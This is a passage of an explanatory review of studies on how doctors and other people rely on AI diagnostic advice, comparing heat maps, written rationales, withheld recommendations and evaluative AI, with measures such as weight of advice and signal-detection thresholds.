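| Explanation | Estimated accuracy on revealing and convincing cases | Mean preference rank (1 is best) | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 2.98 | 36.0 s |
| Heat map | 79.1% | 3.11 | 39.6 s |
| Text | 76.5% | 1.85 | 42.8 s |
| Both | 83.6% | 2.05 | 43.1 s |

A possible reason is that the heat map gives the reader something to compare with the text. If the text describes a shadow in the left lung but the heat map highlights the right shoulder, the reader can tell that something is wrong. But in the misleading and confusing combinations, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and the combined format lowered it by 3.9, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers chose the 80 cases so that explanations of every quality were well represented, and a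 hospital might see a very different mix. Some differences were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but the combined format's advantage on revealing and convincing cases remained significant.

Participants liked text best and rated it most useful. They also judged the "model" with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave equally accurate advice. A hospital that chose the format its doctors preferred would probably choose text alone, which led these participants to accept the most wrong advice.

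### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The two studies' results differ mainly because Spitzer and colleagues let the accuracy of the advice vary with the format, while Kayser and colleagues held it fixed. Where the evidence overlaps, the results are closer than the main findings suggest. Written explanations made no overall difference to accuracy in the X-ray experiment, and step-by-step reasoning had no advantage on the eight cases where GPT-4's advice was equally good in all formats. In both experiments, people were no better at rejecting wrong advice when the model added only text to its answer than when it gave the answer by itself.

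The experiments also differed in how well the quality of the explanation tracked the correctness of the answer. In the radiologists' experiment, every wrong diagnosis that came with step-by-step reasoning also had an incorrect explanation. These errors should be the easiest to catch, yet the radiologists still gave the model's wrong answer about 30% of the time. They never saw a wrong diagnosis with sound reasoning, the combination for which text did the most harm in the X-ray experiment.

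Expertise probably matters too, because a practising radiologist can check a long argument against more knowledge of the disease than a medical student has. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that the 2026 Seoul study of chest imaging found that better rationales increased acceptance of wrong suggestions and expertise reduced it. But Spitzer and colleagues did not test students, and Kayser and colleagues did not test specialist radiologists, so neither experiment shows how much of the difference between their results comes from expertise.

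The tasks required different kinds of checking. The quiz cases often described the scan in words. For the woman with the blind eye, the description already mentioned the mass and the tumours in her liver, so a radiologist could test GPT-4's argument largely against medical knowledge. In the X-ray experiment, the participants had to decide whether a described shadow was there. Advice can also help more with an open question than with a yes-or-no question about pneumonia, because the model may name a disease the doctor hadn't thought of.

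Text guidance takes different forms. The step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words and linked the patient's history, symptoms and scans to a diagnosis. The X-ray explanations imitated sentences from radiology reports, which state a finding and its evidence with little argument. ConfGuide's arguments for and against each finding differ from both, so these results do not establish how doctors would respond to them.

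### Do heat maps help by themselves?

The most favourable result for heat maps comes from a newer experiment by Filippo Pesapane and his team in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds: unaided, with a model's recommendation, and with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heat map. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one step on the scale that radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer. When the radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed the altered ones in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without a heat map and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with one. When they judged the mammogram before seeing the recommendation, heat maps reduced harmful changes of mind from 33.9% to 17.2%.

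There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The heat-map round always came last, so the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time, although at least a month separated the rounds. The errors were also artificial. If the heat maps still reflected the model's original output, they would have conflicted with the altered recommendations and made the errors easier to spot. When a model makes a real mistake, its heat map may be consistent with that mistake.

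Other experiments have been less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them heat maps or similar displays. It also describes an experiment outside the main review in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither hand-made heat maps nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

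In several studies in the review, heat maps or more detailed explanations did little or nothing to improve clinicians' decisions. A model's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it only to 88.5%. When the heat maps prompted surgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. In a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. When 45 emergency doctors used a model with heat maps during routine work, they did not change their diagnoses.

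People also have trouble catching errors from models with a systematic bias. In an earlier experiment, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were 61.7% accurate when they saw biased predictions. With explanations, they were 63.9% accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Simple marks on the image can help people take good advice. *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* (AuntMinnieEurope) reports that doctors outside radiology read chest X-rays significantly better when the advice came with a marked region, while radiologists improved only slightly. But marks also affect how people search the rest of the image. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the software had missed a cancer. *Incorrect AI suggestions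 influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie) reports that on cases like these, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and readers spent less time looking closely. They probably took the absence of a mark to mean that there was no cancer.

### Similar cases, contrasts and clinical concepts

Only six of the 51 studies in the review directly tested whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong answers. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. But explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. More trust is useful only if the model is reliable, because a doctor who trusts a wrong answer more is less likely to catch it.

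In both studies that found a benefit, people had to make comparisons. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw contrasting explanations with evidence for and against a diagnosis, much like ConfGuide's arguments. Ud Din and colleagues think such formats help because the reader has to evaluate alternatives instead of looking at a highlighted area. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from 26 clinicians in total.

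Formats that require comparison can fail too. The ranked list also presented alternatives with reasons, yet the radiologists followed its wrong answers more than those of any other format. One difference is that a ranking indicates which alternative to prefer, whereas people must weigh evidence for and against a diagnosis themselves. No experiment described here has compared the two formats directly.

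Another approach explains the model's answer in terms doctors already use, such as anatomical landmarks. Studies of prostate scans suggest this is more useful than heat maps. Ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar displays poorly because the displays often marked the wrong place. In another study, seven radiologists did well with explanations based on clinical concepts. These were different experiments with few participants. In a study of six clinicians, explanations built on concepts and typical examples increased confidence in the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

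### Stated uncertainty and dialogue

Guidance can also show where the model is unsure. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) tested this with nine physicians who reviewed a model's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. When the physicians also saw the model's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their review time per scan fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. The paper treats both changes as improvements, which they would be if the physicians looked quickly at the reliable parts and carefully at the doubtful ones. But trust could also rise and reviews get shorter because the physicians had stopped checking, and neither measure can distinguish between these explanations.

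In a dialogue, the model can respond to what the doctor thinks. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians and a language model each assessed diagnostic cases independently. The model then wrote a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that worked with it.

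The synthesis could help catch errors because it shows the doctor which points are disputed. But the comparison group had no help from the model, so the gain could have come from the model's opinion rather than the dialogue. A fairer test would give one group the same opinion without the synthesis.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a study of a text-only diagnostic system, gives some indirect support for this kind of structure. Physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the system was wrong, but they were more susceptible to its errors when its output came early and with little to help them interpret it. The paper recommends separating the step that proposes diagnoses from the step that weighs the evidence. Physicians could then see which statements come from the patient's case and which from general medical knowledge.

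### Evidence that the reader can check

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants accepted or rejected a model's verdict on a claim. They received an explanation and could open two passages of evidence. Sixty-four percent opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The evidence was participants' main source for judging the verdict. Two kinds of written explanation did not differ significantly in how useful people found them.

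In radiology, the closest equivalent of those passages is the image itself. A doctor can test the statement "The heart spans 60% of the chest" with an on-screen ruler, and a marked outline of the heart would make the test quicker. "The appearance is consistent with heart failure" gives the doctor nothing specific to measure. The formats that Spitzer and colleagues and Kayser and colleagues tested were not designed around this difference, so its effect on doctors' decisions is still unmeasured.

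Checkable statements also help only when people check them. The fact-checkers had to judge one verdict at a time and could open the evidence with a click. In the X-ray experiment, where the image stayed on screen throughout, participants spent no more time on cases with poor explanations than on cases with good ones.

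## How often do people follow wrong guidance, and who does so most?

Estimates of how often people follow wrong guidance depend heavily on whether researchers count everyone whose final answer matches the wrong guidance or only those who switched to it from a right answer.

### Overturned judgements

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. In the session with AI, they gave their own answer, saw the answer of an image classifier (not a vision-language model) with a confidence score and a heat map, and then gave a final answer. The classifier was wrong on 15 of the 50 X-rays, according to the labels in the public collection they came from.

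The students' final answers matched a wrong answer from the classifier about 400 times in 2,550 decisions. But they changed only 59 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the classifier's output, so in roughly 340 of the 400 cases they had already been wrong. The same data therefore yield three very different rates:

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Final answer matches a wrong answer from the classifier, out of all decisions | 15.6% |
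| Right answer overturned, out of all decisions | 2.3% |
| Right answer overturned, out of decisions where the student was right and the classifier wrong | about 14% |

The last figure assumes that every change was towards the classifier's answer. It is the best of the three for judging how well people resist wrong advice. The second figure indicates how many new errors the advice causes. It falls when the model makes fewer mistakes, even if people are no more careful.

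### When the answer key is in doubt

All these rates require knowing when the model was wrong. Baltay and colleagues scored the students' decisions a second time, using the gradings of a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. The panel considered 23 of the 50 X-rays borderline. Over-reliance, as a share of all decisions scored, varied with the answer key:

| Answer key | X-rays scored | Over-reliance |
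|---|---|---|
| Collection's labels | All 50 | 15.6% |
| Collection's labels | The 27 clear ones | 11.4% |
| Panel's gradings | The 27 clear ones | 7.8% |
| Panel's gradings, borderline counted as healthy | All 50 | 13.9% |
| Panel's gradings, borderline counted as diseased | All 50 | 20.9% |

The fall from 11.4% to 7.8% comes from five X-rays that the collection labels healthy but the panel graded as diseased. The classifier had labeled three of them diseased, so 101 decisions that had counted as over-reliance now count as correct. It had labeled the other two healthy, so 51 decisions that had counted as correct now count as over-reliance.

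The benefit of the advice also depended on the answer key. Under the collection's labels, accuracy rose significantly, from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. Under the panel's gradings of the clear X-rays, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the gain under the collection's labels came from the borderline X-rays. The classifier was trained on labels from the same collection, so on those X-rays its advice may have brought students' answers closer to the collection's labeling conventions rather than improved their diagnoses.

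The panel's gradings may be no closer to the truth. Its members' agreement on the five-grade scale was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so nobody can say which over-reliance rate is right. The students were also not doctors, and the researchers chose the X-rays so that the classifier would make many mistakes. But a disputed answer key could distort any study of debatable findings, including the tests of SLOG, whose labels a program extracted from old reports.

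### The weight of advice

Some judgements are estimates, so they can be closer to or further from the truth without being simply right or wrong. For these, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The AI's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight is

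(30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5.

The weight ranges from 0, if the pathologist ignored the advice, to 1, if the pathologist adopted it completely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite averages of about 0.30 for advice from other people and 0.45 for advice from algorithms. In a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI, the average was 0.54. A substantial weight can be sensible, because the best policy with two independent and equally accurate estimates is usually to average them, which gives a weight of 0.5.

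The measure doesn't account for the correct answer, so the pathologist's weight is 0.5 whether the sample contains 20% or 40% tumour cells. It is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, which leaves out every case where the AI confirms a mistake. When the two are close, small changes in the person's estimate can produce extreme weights. For example, an initial estimate of 20%, advice of 22% and a final estimate of 26% give a weight of 3. Researchers often set weights above 1 to 1 and negative weights to 0, which hides cases where people went past the advice or moved away from it. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which half the people adopt the advice and half ignore it has the same average weight as one in which everybody moves halfway towards it.

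Rosbach and colleagues also used a variant that always stays between 0 and 1:

|final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|).

This loses the direction of the change. If the pathologist lowers an estimate from 20% to 10% after the AI advises 40%, the original weight is −0.5, but the variant is 0.25, as if the pathologist had partly followed the AI.

For a yes-or-no question, the weight of advice can only be 0 or 1, so its average is the share of people who switch to the model's answer among those who initially disagree with it. Guidance that describes an image without giving an answer provides no advice value to put into the formula.

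### Pathologists with and without a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Twenty-five were pathologists, and most of the participants had more than 15 years of experience. The advice came from a program that detects and counts cells, not from a vision-language model. Its detections were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

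| | Mean error alone | Mean error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

The gain from AI was statistically significant overall, although the round with AI always came second, so practice may have contributed.

To count how often the AI overturned a correct judgement, the researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without it followed it to the wrong side. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. Because the 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI, the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong.

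The AI also led experts to correct 29 wrong judgements. On this clinically important question, following the AI harmed nine more judgements than it helped, even though the estimates were closer to the truth on average. An error of a few percentage points matters little at 60% tumour cells but can decide whether a sample near the cut-off qualifies for the test.

The researchers then modelled the final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring that persists even when the advice is poor.

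Part of these weights could have arisen without any influence from the AI. If a pathologist ignored the AI and simply looked at the image again, both of the pathologist's estimates and the AI's would roughly follow the true percentage, so the model would still give the AI a positive weight. Some experts would also have crossed the 25% line on a second look without advice. A second unaided round would have shown how much of the change was due to the AI. The knee X-ray experiment is stronger in this respect because the students answered immediately before they saw the classifier's output.

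The average of the variant measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, a statistically significant increase. There were 19 overturned judgements in each condition. The final estimates in those cases were further from the truth under the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases and such varied errors, this could be chance. A countdown for each image also differs from the pressure of a long list of waiting samples.

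More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The variant measure fell by 0.06 with each step through four bands of experience, a total of 0.18 from under five years to over 15, though only two people were in the lowest band. Experts who were more confident when working alone also tended to follow the AI slightly less, a result of borderline statistical significance. But those who were more confident during the round with AI tended to follow it more. The AI may have reassured them, which led them to follow it, or agreeing with it may have made them feel more certain. Experienced experts did not necessarily use the AI better, since they may also have given too little weight to good advice.

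### The mammogram experiment

A much starker result dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for describing findings and deciding what to do next. An AI system supposedly suggested a category for each mammogram, but the experimenters had chosen the suggestions themselves. All were correct for the first ten mammograms, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the size of each group:

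| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop of about 60 points among inexperienced radiologists probably combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice. The study had no unaided baseline to separate the two effects. If these radiologists would have chosen the correct category 60% of the time alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20.

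*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives further reasons not to apply these figures to hospitals. The ten correct suggestions at the start served to build trust, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The 30% error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, so radiologists would see wrong suggestions less often in practice.

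However, radiologists who rarely see the system fail may check its advice less. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even very experienced radiologists, but it cannot show how often this happens in routine screening.

Dratsch suggests in the press release that showing the system's confidence could help radiologists resist its mistakes. This would be a weak safeguard with the language systems that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, because the systems' confidence stayed high even when their answers were wrong.

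### How far expertise protects

In two other experiments, wrong advice had little or no effect on the most experienced participants. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 radiology residents decided what to do about 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT wrote the cases, which described the scans but included no images. Each case came with an "AI" estimate of cancer risk, which the researchers deliberately made wrong in one of two versions.

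Residents in their first three years chose the correct next step 77.3% of the time when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers that the AI rated too low, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Wrong estimates had almost no effect on residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Their accuracy was 90.7% with right estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. They were also better at recognising wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the junior residents.

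*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows a similar pattern with real brain scans. An AI system marked possible aneurysms, and the results below are for scans where the mark was a false alarm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers might not appear in a larger sample.

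The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment may have done so much worse partly by chance, since there were only five of them. The kind of error probably matters too. In the invented breast cases, the wrong risk estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points and contradicted the written findings, so a resident who understood the findings could catch the error without interpreting an image. Even a specialist can be less sure when choosing between neighbouring categories on a mammogram.

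Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to keep people from following wrong guidance. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult a language model's suggestions on six written cases, but for one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert, so some of the problem is how people treat advice in general.

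### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

None of the advice in these experiments came from a vision-language model that had interpreted the image. The Seoul chest imaging study, which Taehee Lee and colleagues published in *Radiology* in August 2026, comes closer. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans. According to RT Medical, they worked alone in the first session, then received a suggested diagnosis and rationale in the second from one of two models, assigned at random.

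AuntMinnie reports that GPT-5, given clinical information and a radiologist's written description of the images, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, given the same clinical information and the images themselves, was right in 27%. Only GPT-4o therefore acted as a vision-language model. AuntMinnie attributes the difference to the written descriptions, but GPT-5 is also newer and stronger, and the study did not test both models on the same input.

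The researchers measured how various factors were associated with the readers' response. They report odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that an outcome becomes more likely and a value below 1 that it becomes less likely. The last column below shows how each ratio would change an invented starting probability of 40%:

| Factor | Reader's response | Odds ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
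| Better rationale | Rejects a right suggestion | 0.79 | 34% |
| Better rationale | Accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | 53% |
| Greater expertise | Accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | 26% |
| Greater confidence of the reader | Accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 35% |

Better rationales thus reduced under-reliance, but they increased over-reliance by more. The odds ratio for accepting wrong suggestions was 1.71, compared with 1.27 for accepting right ones (the inverse of 0.79 for rejecting them). This fits the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, where better explanations made wrong advice more credible.

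AuntMinnie describes a case for each effect. A 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection, in his lungs. Three of five readers initially chose another diagnosis, but all five were right after they saw the model's correct suggestion and a rationale that scored 5 out of 5. A 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma. Its rationale, which described the mass on her CT scan in detail, scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

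Expertise was also associated with handling suggestions well overall (odds ratio 2.06), as was the model's confidence (3.82). If the model was more often right when it was confident, readers could have done well by simply accepting its confident suggestions, so the second result does not prove that they knew how to use its confidence. The association with confidence was weaker among experts, who may have relied more on their own view of the case.

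These are associations, because the researchers randomised only which model a reader received. A rationale may have scored highly because the case had striking features that would have drawn readers towards the same wrong diagnosis anyway. With only ten readers, the finding on expertise also rests on comparing two very small groups. The cases came from a teaching collection and were probably harder than routine ones, and the answer key was each case author's diagnosis.

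In the more accurate arrangement, a radiologist had described the images and GPT-5 named the diagnosis, the reverse of the roles in learning to guide. Because an expert had already picked out what mattered in the scan, the 76% accuracy of GPT-5's suggestions is weak evidence of how far a reader could trust a model that has to find those features itself.

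## Does the person stay in charge if the recommendation is withheld or the person judges first?

In most of the experiments on wrong guidance, the model gave an answer and people followed it too often. One remedy is to leave the answer out. Banerjee and colleagues expect the "learning to guide" method to prevent automation bias because it does this. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) makes a similar argument about decision support in general, expecting less over-reliance because "there is no recommendation to follow". The other remedy is to have the person judge the case before seeing the model's output.

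### How a description can act as a recommendation

A person who receives no answer cannot copy it unchecked. But a description can contain the answer in another form.

A radiologist who reads that the coughing man's heart "spans 60% of the chest width" will immediately conclude that it is enlarged, and will do so just as quickly if the model measured wrongly. In SLOG's test with coloured shapes, a simple program could work out every decision from the text.

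A description also directs attention. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, a clinical case study from 2025, counts this as an advantage and describes a system that avoids forcing a recommendation on the user "while still guiding attention". Guiding attention also lets the model influence which diagnoses the doctor considers. ConfGuide's filter openly drops findings from the list, and an ordinary description has the same effect whenever it leaves something out.

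The reply is that a doctor can check and weigh a description more easily than a bare verdict. If the model says the heart is 60% as wide as the chest, the doctor can measure it, and can discount even a correct figure if the direction of the X-ray magnified the heart. A description also keeps the doctor's attention on the patient, whereas a recommendation makes the doctor judge both whether the heart is enlarged and whether the model is right about it.

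This reply works well when the text makes a specific claim. It is weaker for omissions, because a person can notice that the model has left out a shadow in the lung only by reading the whole image independently. It also assumes that people do the checking, which experiments have to test.

### Explanations without answers

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two pictured meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. For each nutrition fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, participants answered three related questions, the first without help, the second with help from a simulated AI system, and the third without help again. The second answer showed whether the help improved decisions, and the third showed whether people had learned from it.

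The researchers measured improvement as a share of what was possible:

(later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score).

Someone who rises from 60% to 76% correct has gained 16 of a possible 40 points, which gives 0.40. A decline is divided by the first score instead. Each of the three experiments used a different kind of help. After each answer, participants in the comparison condition learned only whether it was right.

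| Help from the AI system | Improvement while helped | Same question in the comparison condition | Learning afterwards | Learning in the comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Person answers first, then sees both | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions, but only the explanation without the recommendation led people to learn significantly more than in the comparison condition. A replication gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people had to think about the explanation to use it, whereas a recommendation let them skip that step. Answering first did not have this effect, perhaps because people then just accepted or rejected the system's answer.

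This supports the idea that a person does more of the thinking when the answer is missing. It also supports the objection, because the explanation nearly revealed the answer. If one meal contains avocado and the question is about fat, "Avocados are a significant source of fat" leaves little to decide. Since people used true explanations to reach the right answer, false ones could presumably mislead them. The experiments could not test this because the simulated system was always right.

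There are other reasons for caution. The page layout drew attention to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others. People who enjoy demanding thought learned more from explanations alone than people who don't, with scores of 0.39 and 0.26. No participants were making decisions in their own profession.

### Evaluative AI

In Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, the person supplies the hypotheses instead of the machine. He illustrates it with two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. Most decision support works like Bluster, and Miller wants it to work like Prudence.

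A doctor using such a system for the man with the cough might first propose heart failure. The system could list the enlarged heart as evidence for it and the lack of fluid in the lungs as evidence against it. The doctor might then propose fluid in the sac around the heart and get a new list. In ConfGuide, by contrast, a filter selects which findings to argue about.

Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. They tend to think of a few likely explanations by intuition, then look for evidence that supports or undermines each one. A system that starts with its own answer interrupts this process and encourages people to fixate on that answer.

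Unlike Bluster, Prudence only comments on the doctor's ideas, so it will not mention the right disease if the doctor never thinks of it. Miller therefore allows the system to help narrow the options to a manageable set, but this returns part of the selection to the machine. He also limits the proposal to infrequent decisions that have medium or high stakes and leave time to explore. That would exclude a long queue of routine chest X-rays, though a difficult scan might qualify.

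When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues showed that people's preferences are a poor guide to their performance, so evaluative AI has to be judged by how well people decide when they use it.

### What happens when the evidence is wrong

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the approach by asking 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model they used was right about six of the houses and wrong about the other six.

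The evidence came from a measure called the weight of evidence. For one feature of a house and one price category, it is

log (probability of the feature in that category ÷ probability of the feature in the other categories).

If 60% of expensive houses have high-quality construction but only 20% of the others do, the weight is log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight is evidence against the category, and a weight of zero means the feature is not evidence for or against it.

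One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to. The last group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
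| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 points |
| Evidence for all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

The last column matters most for appropriate reliance. People who saw the recommendation followed it nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Hiding it reduced agreement in both cases, so over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose. Showing evidence for every option reduced agreement mainly when the model was wrong. The people who saw this evidence also gave the best probability estimates and took no longer than the other groups.

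The experiment had no unaided group, so the remaining 53.3% agreement with the wrong model is hard to interpret. Someone who picked prices at random would match a wrong answer a third of the time, and people may misjudge the same houses that the model does. In a smaller follow-up, people who saw evidence for the hidden recommendation often ignored it and judged from the house's features. The model may therefore have had little influence on their 54.2% agreement with its wrong answers.

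The follow-up also produced the clearest case of withholding the answer failing to protect people. The model made no recommendation, but all its evidence for one house favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Le and colleagues report that every participant chose medium, but the price was high. They call this deceptive evidence. An unaided group might have made the same mistake, but the evidence gave no one a reason to avoid it.

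Not every test has found a benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), giving participants arguments for and against each option did not improve their performance, and they engaged with the arguments only superficially.

### Evaluative AI for images

Researchers have built tools of this kind for diagnosing skin cancer from images. One, described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), breaks a picture of a skin lesion down into concepts and shows which of them support or contradict each possible diagnosis. The user chooses which diagnosis to examine.

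The prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) also lets the user correct the evidence. It lists the model's observations, with those the user has confirmed in blue and unverified ones in grey. The user can add evidence, remove it, or switch it between supporting and opposing a diagnosis. A doctor can therefore remove a false observation before it affects the weighing of the diagnoses, which reduces one of the dangers of having a model describe an image. But when confirmed evidence makes another diagnosis plausible, the system suggests it. In the paper's example, melanoma appears as a new option after the user refines the evidence. This could save a patient whose doctor hadn't thought of melanoma, but it is also a recommendation about what to consider.

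Both papers demonstrate how evaluative AI could work with images, but neither shows that it improves diagnoses. The closest evidence from clinicians is the small study described earlier, in which ten clinicians benefited from contrasting explanations. The larger experiments had lay people judge house prices and solve puzzles.

### A lower threshold for saying yes

A recommendation can change how people decide without changing how many mistakes they make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, examined this using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes.

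The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of real findings that a person reports, and the false alarm rate F is how often the person reports a finding that isn't there. The function Z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

ability = Z(H) − Z(F)
threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Suppose one doctor detects 69% of enlarged hearts and raises false alarms on 31% of normal ones. Another detects 84% and raises false alarms on 50%. Both have an ability of about 1.0, but the first has a threshold of 0 and the second has a threshold of −0.5, so the second doctor needs less evidence before reporting an enlarged heart.

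In the experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI output was correct 70% of the time. The researchers compared four forms of help with no help at all:

| Help | Change in threshold compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
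| Evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw a recommendation became more willing to say that a theme was present. Adding an explanation was associated with the largest shift, which fits the finding that written explanations make people agree with a model more often. People who worked without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only the recommendation.

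Benk and Miller's result is too weak to establish their conclusion that people keep their own standard of evidence when they receive no recommendation. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.21 to 0.03 for the shift in the group without a recommendation, and that interval includes the shift they found for a bare recommendation. A lower threshold is also not always worse. Participants without help were very cautious about saying yes, and a doctor screening for cancer may be right to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer tumours. The shift matters for the question of who leads because the system changed the participants' standard when they had not decided to change it.

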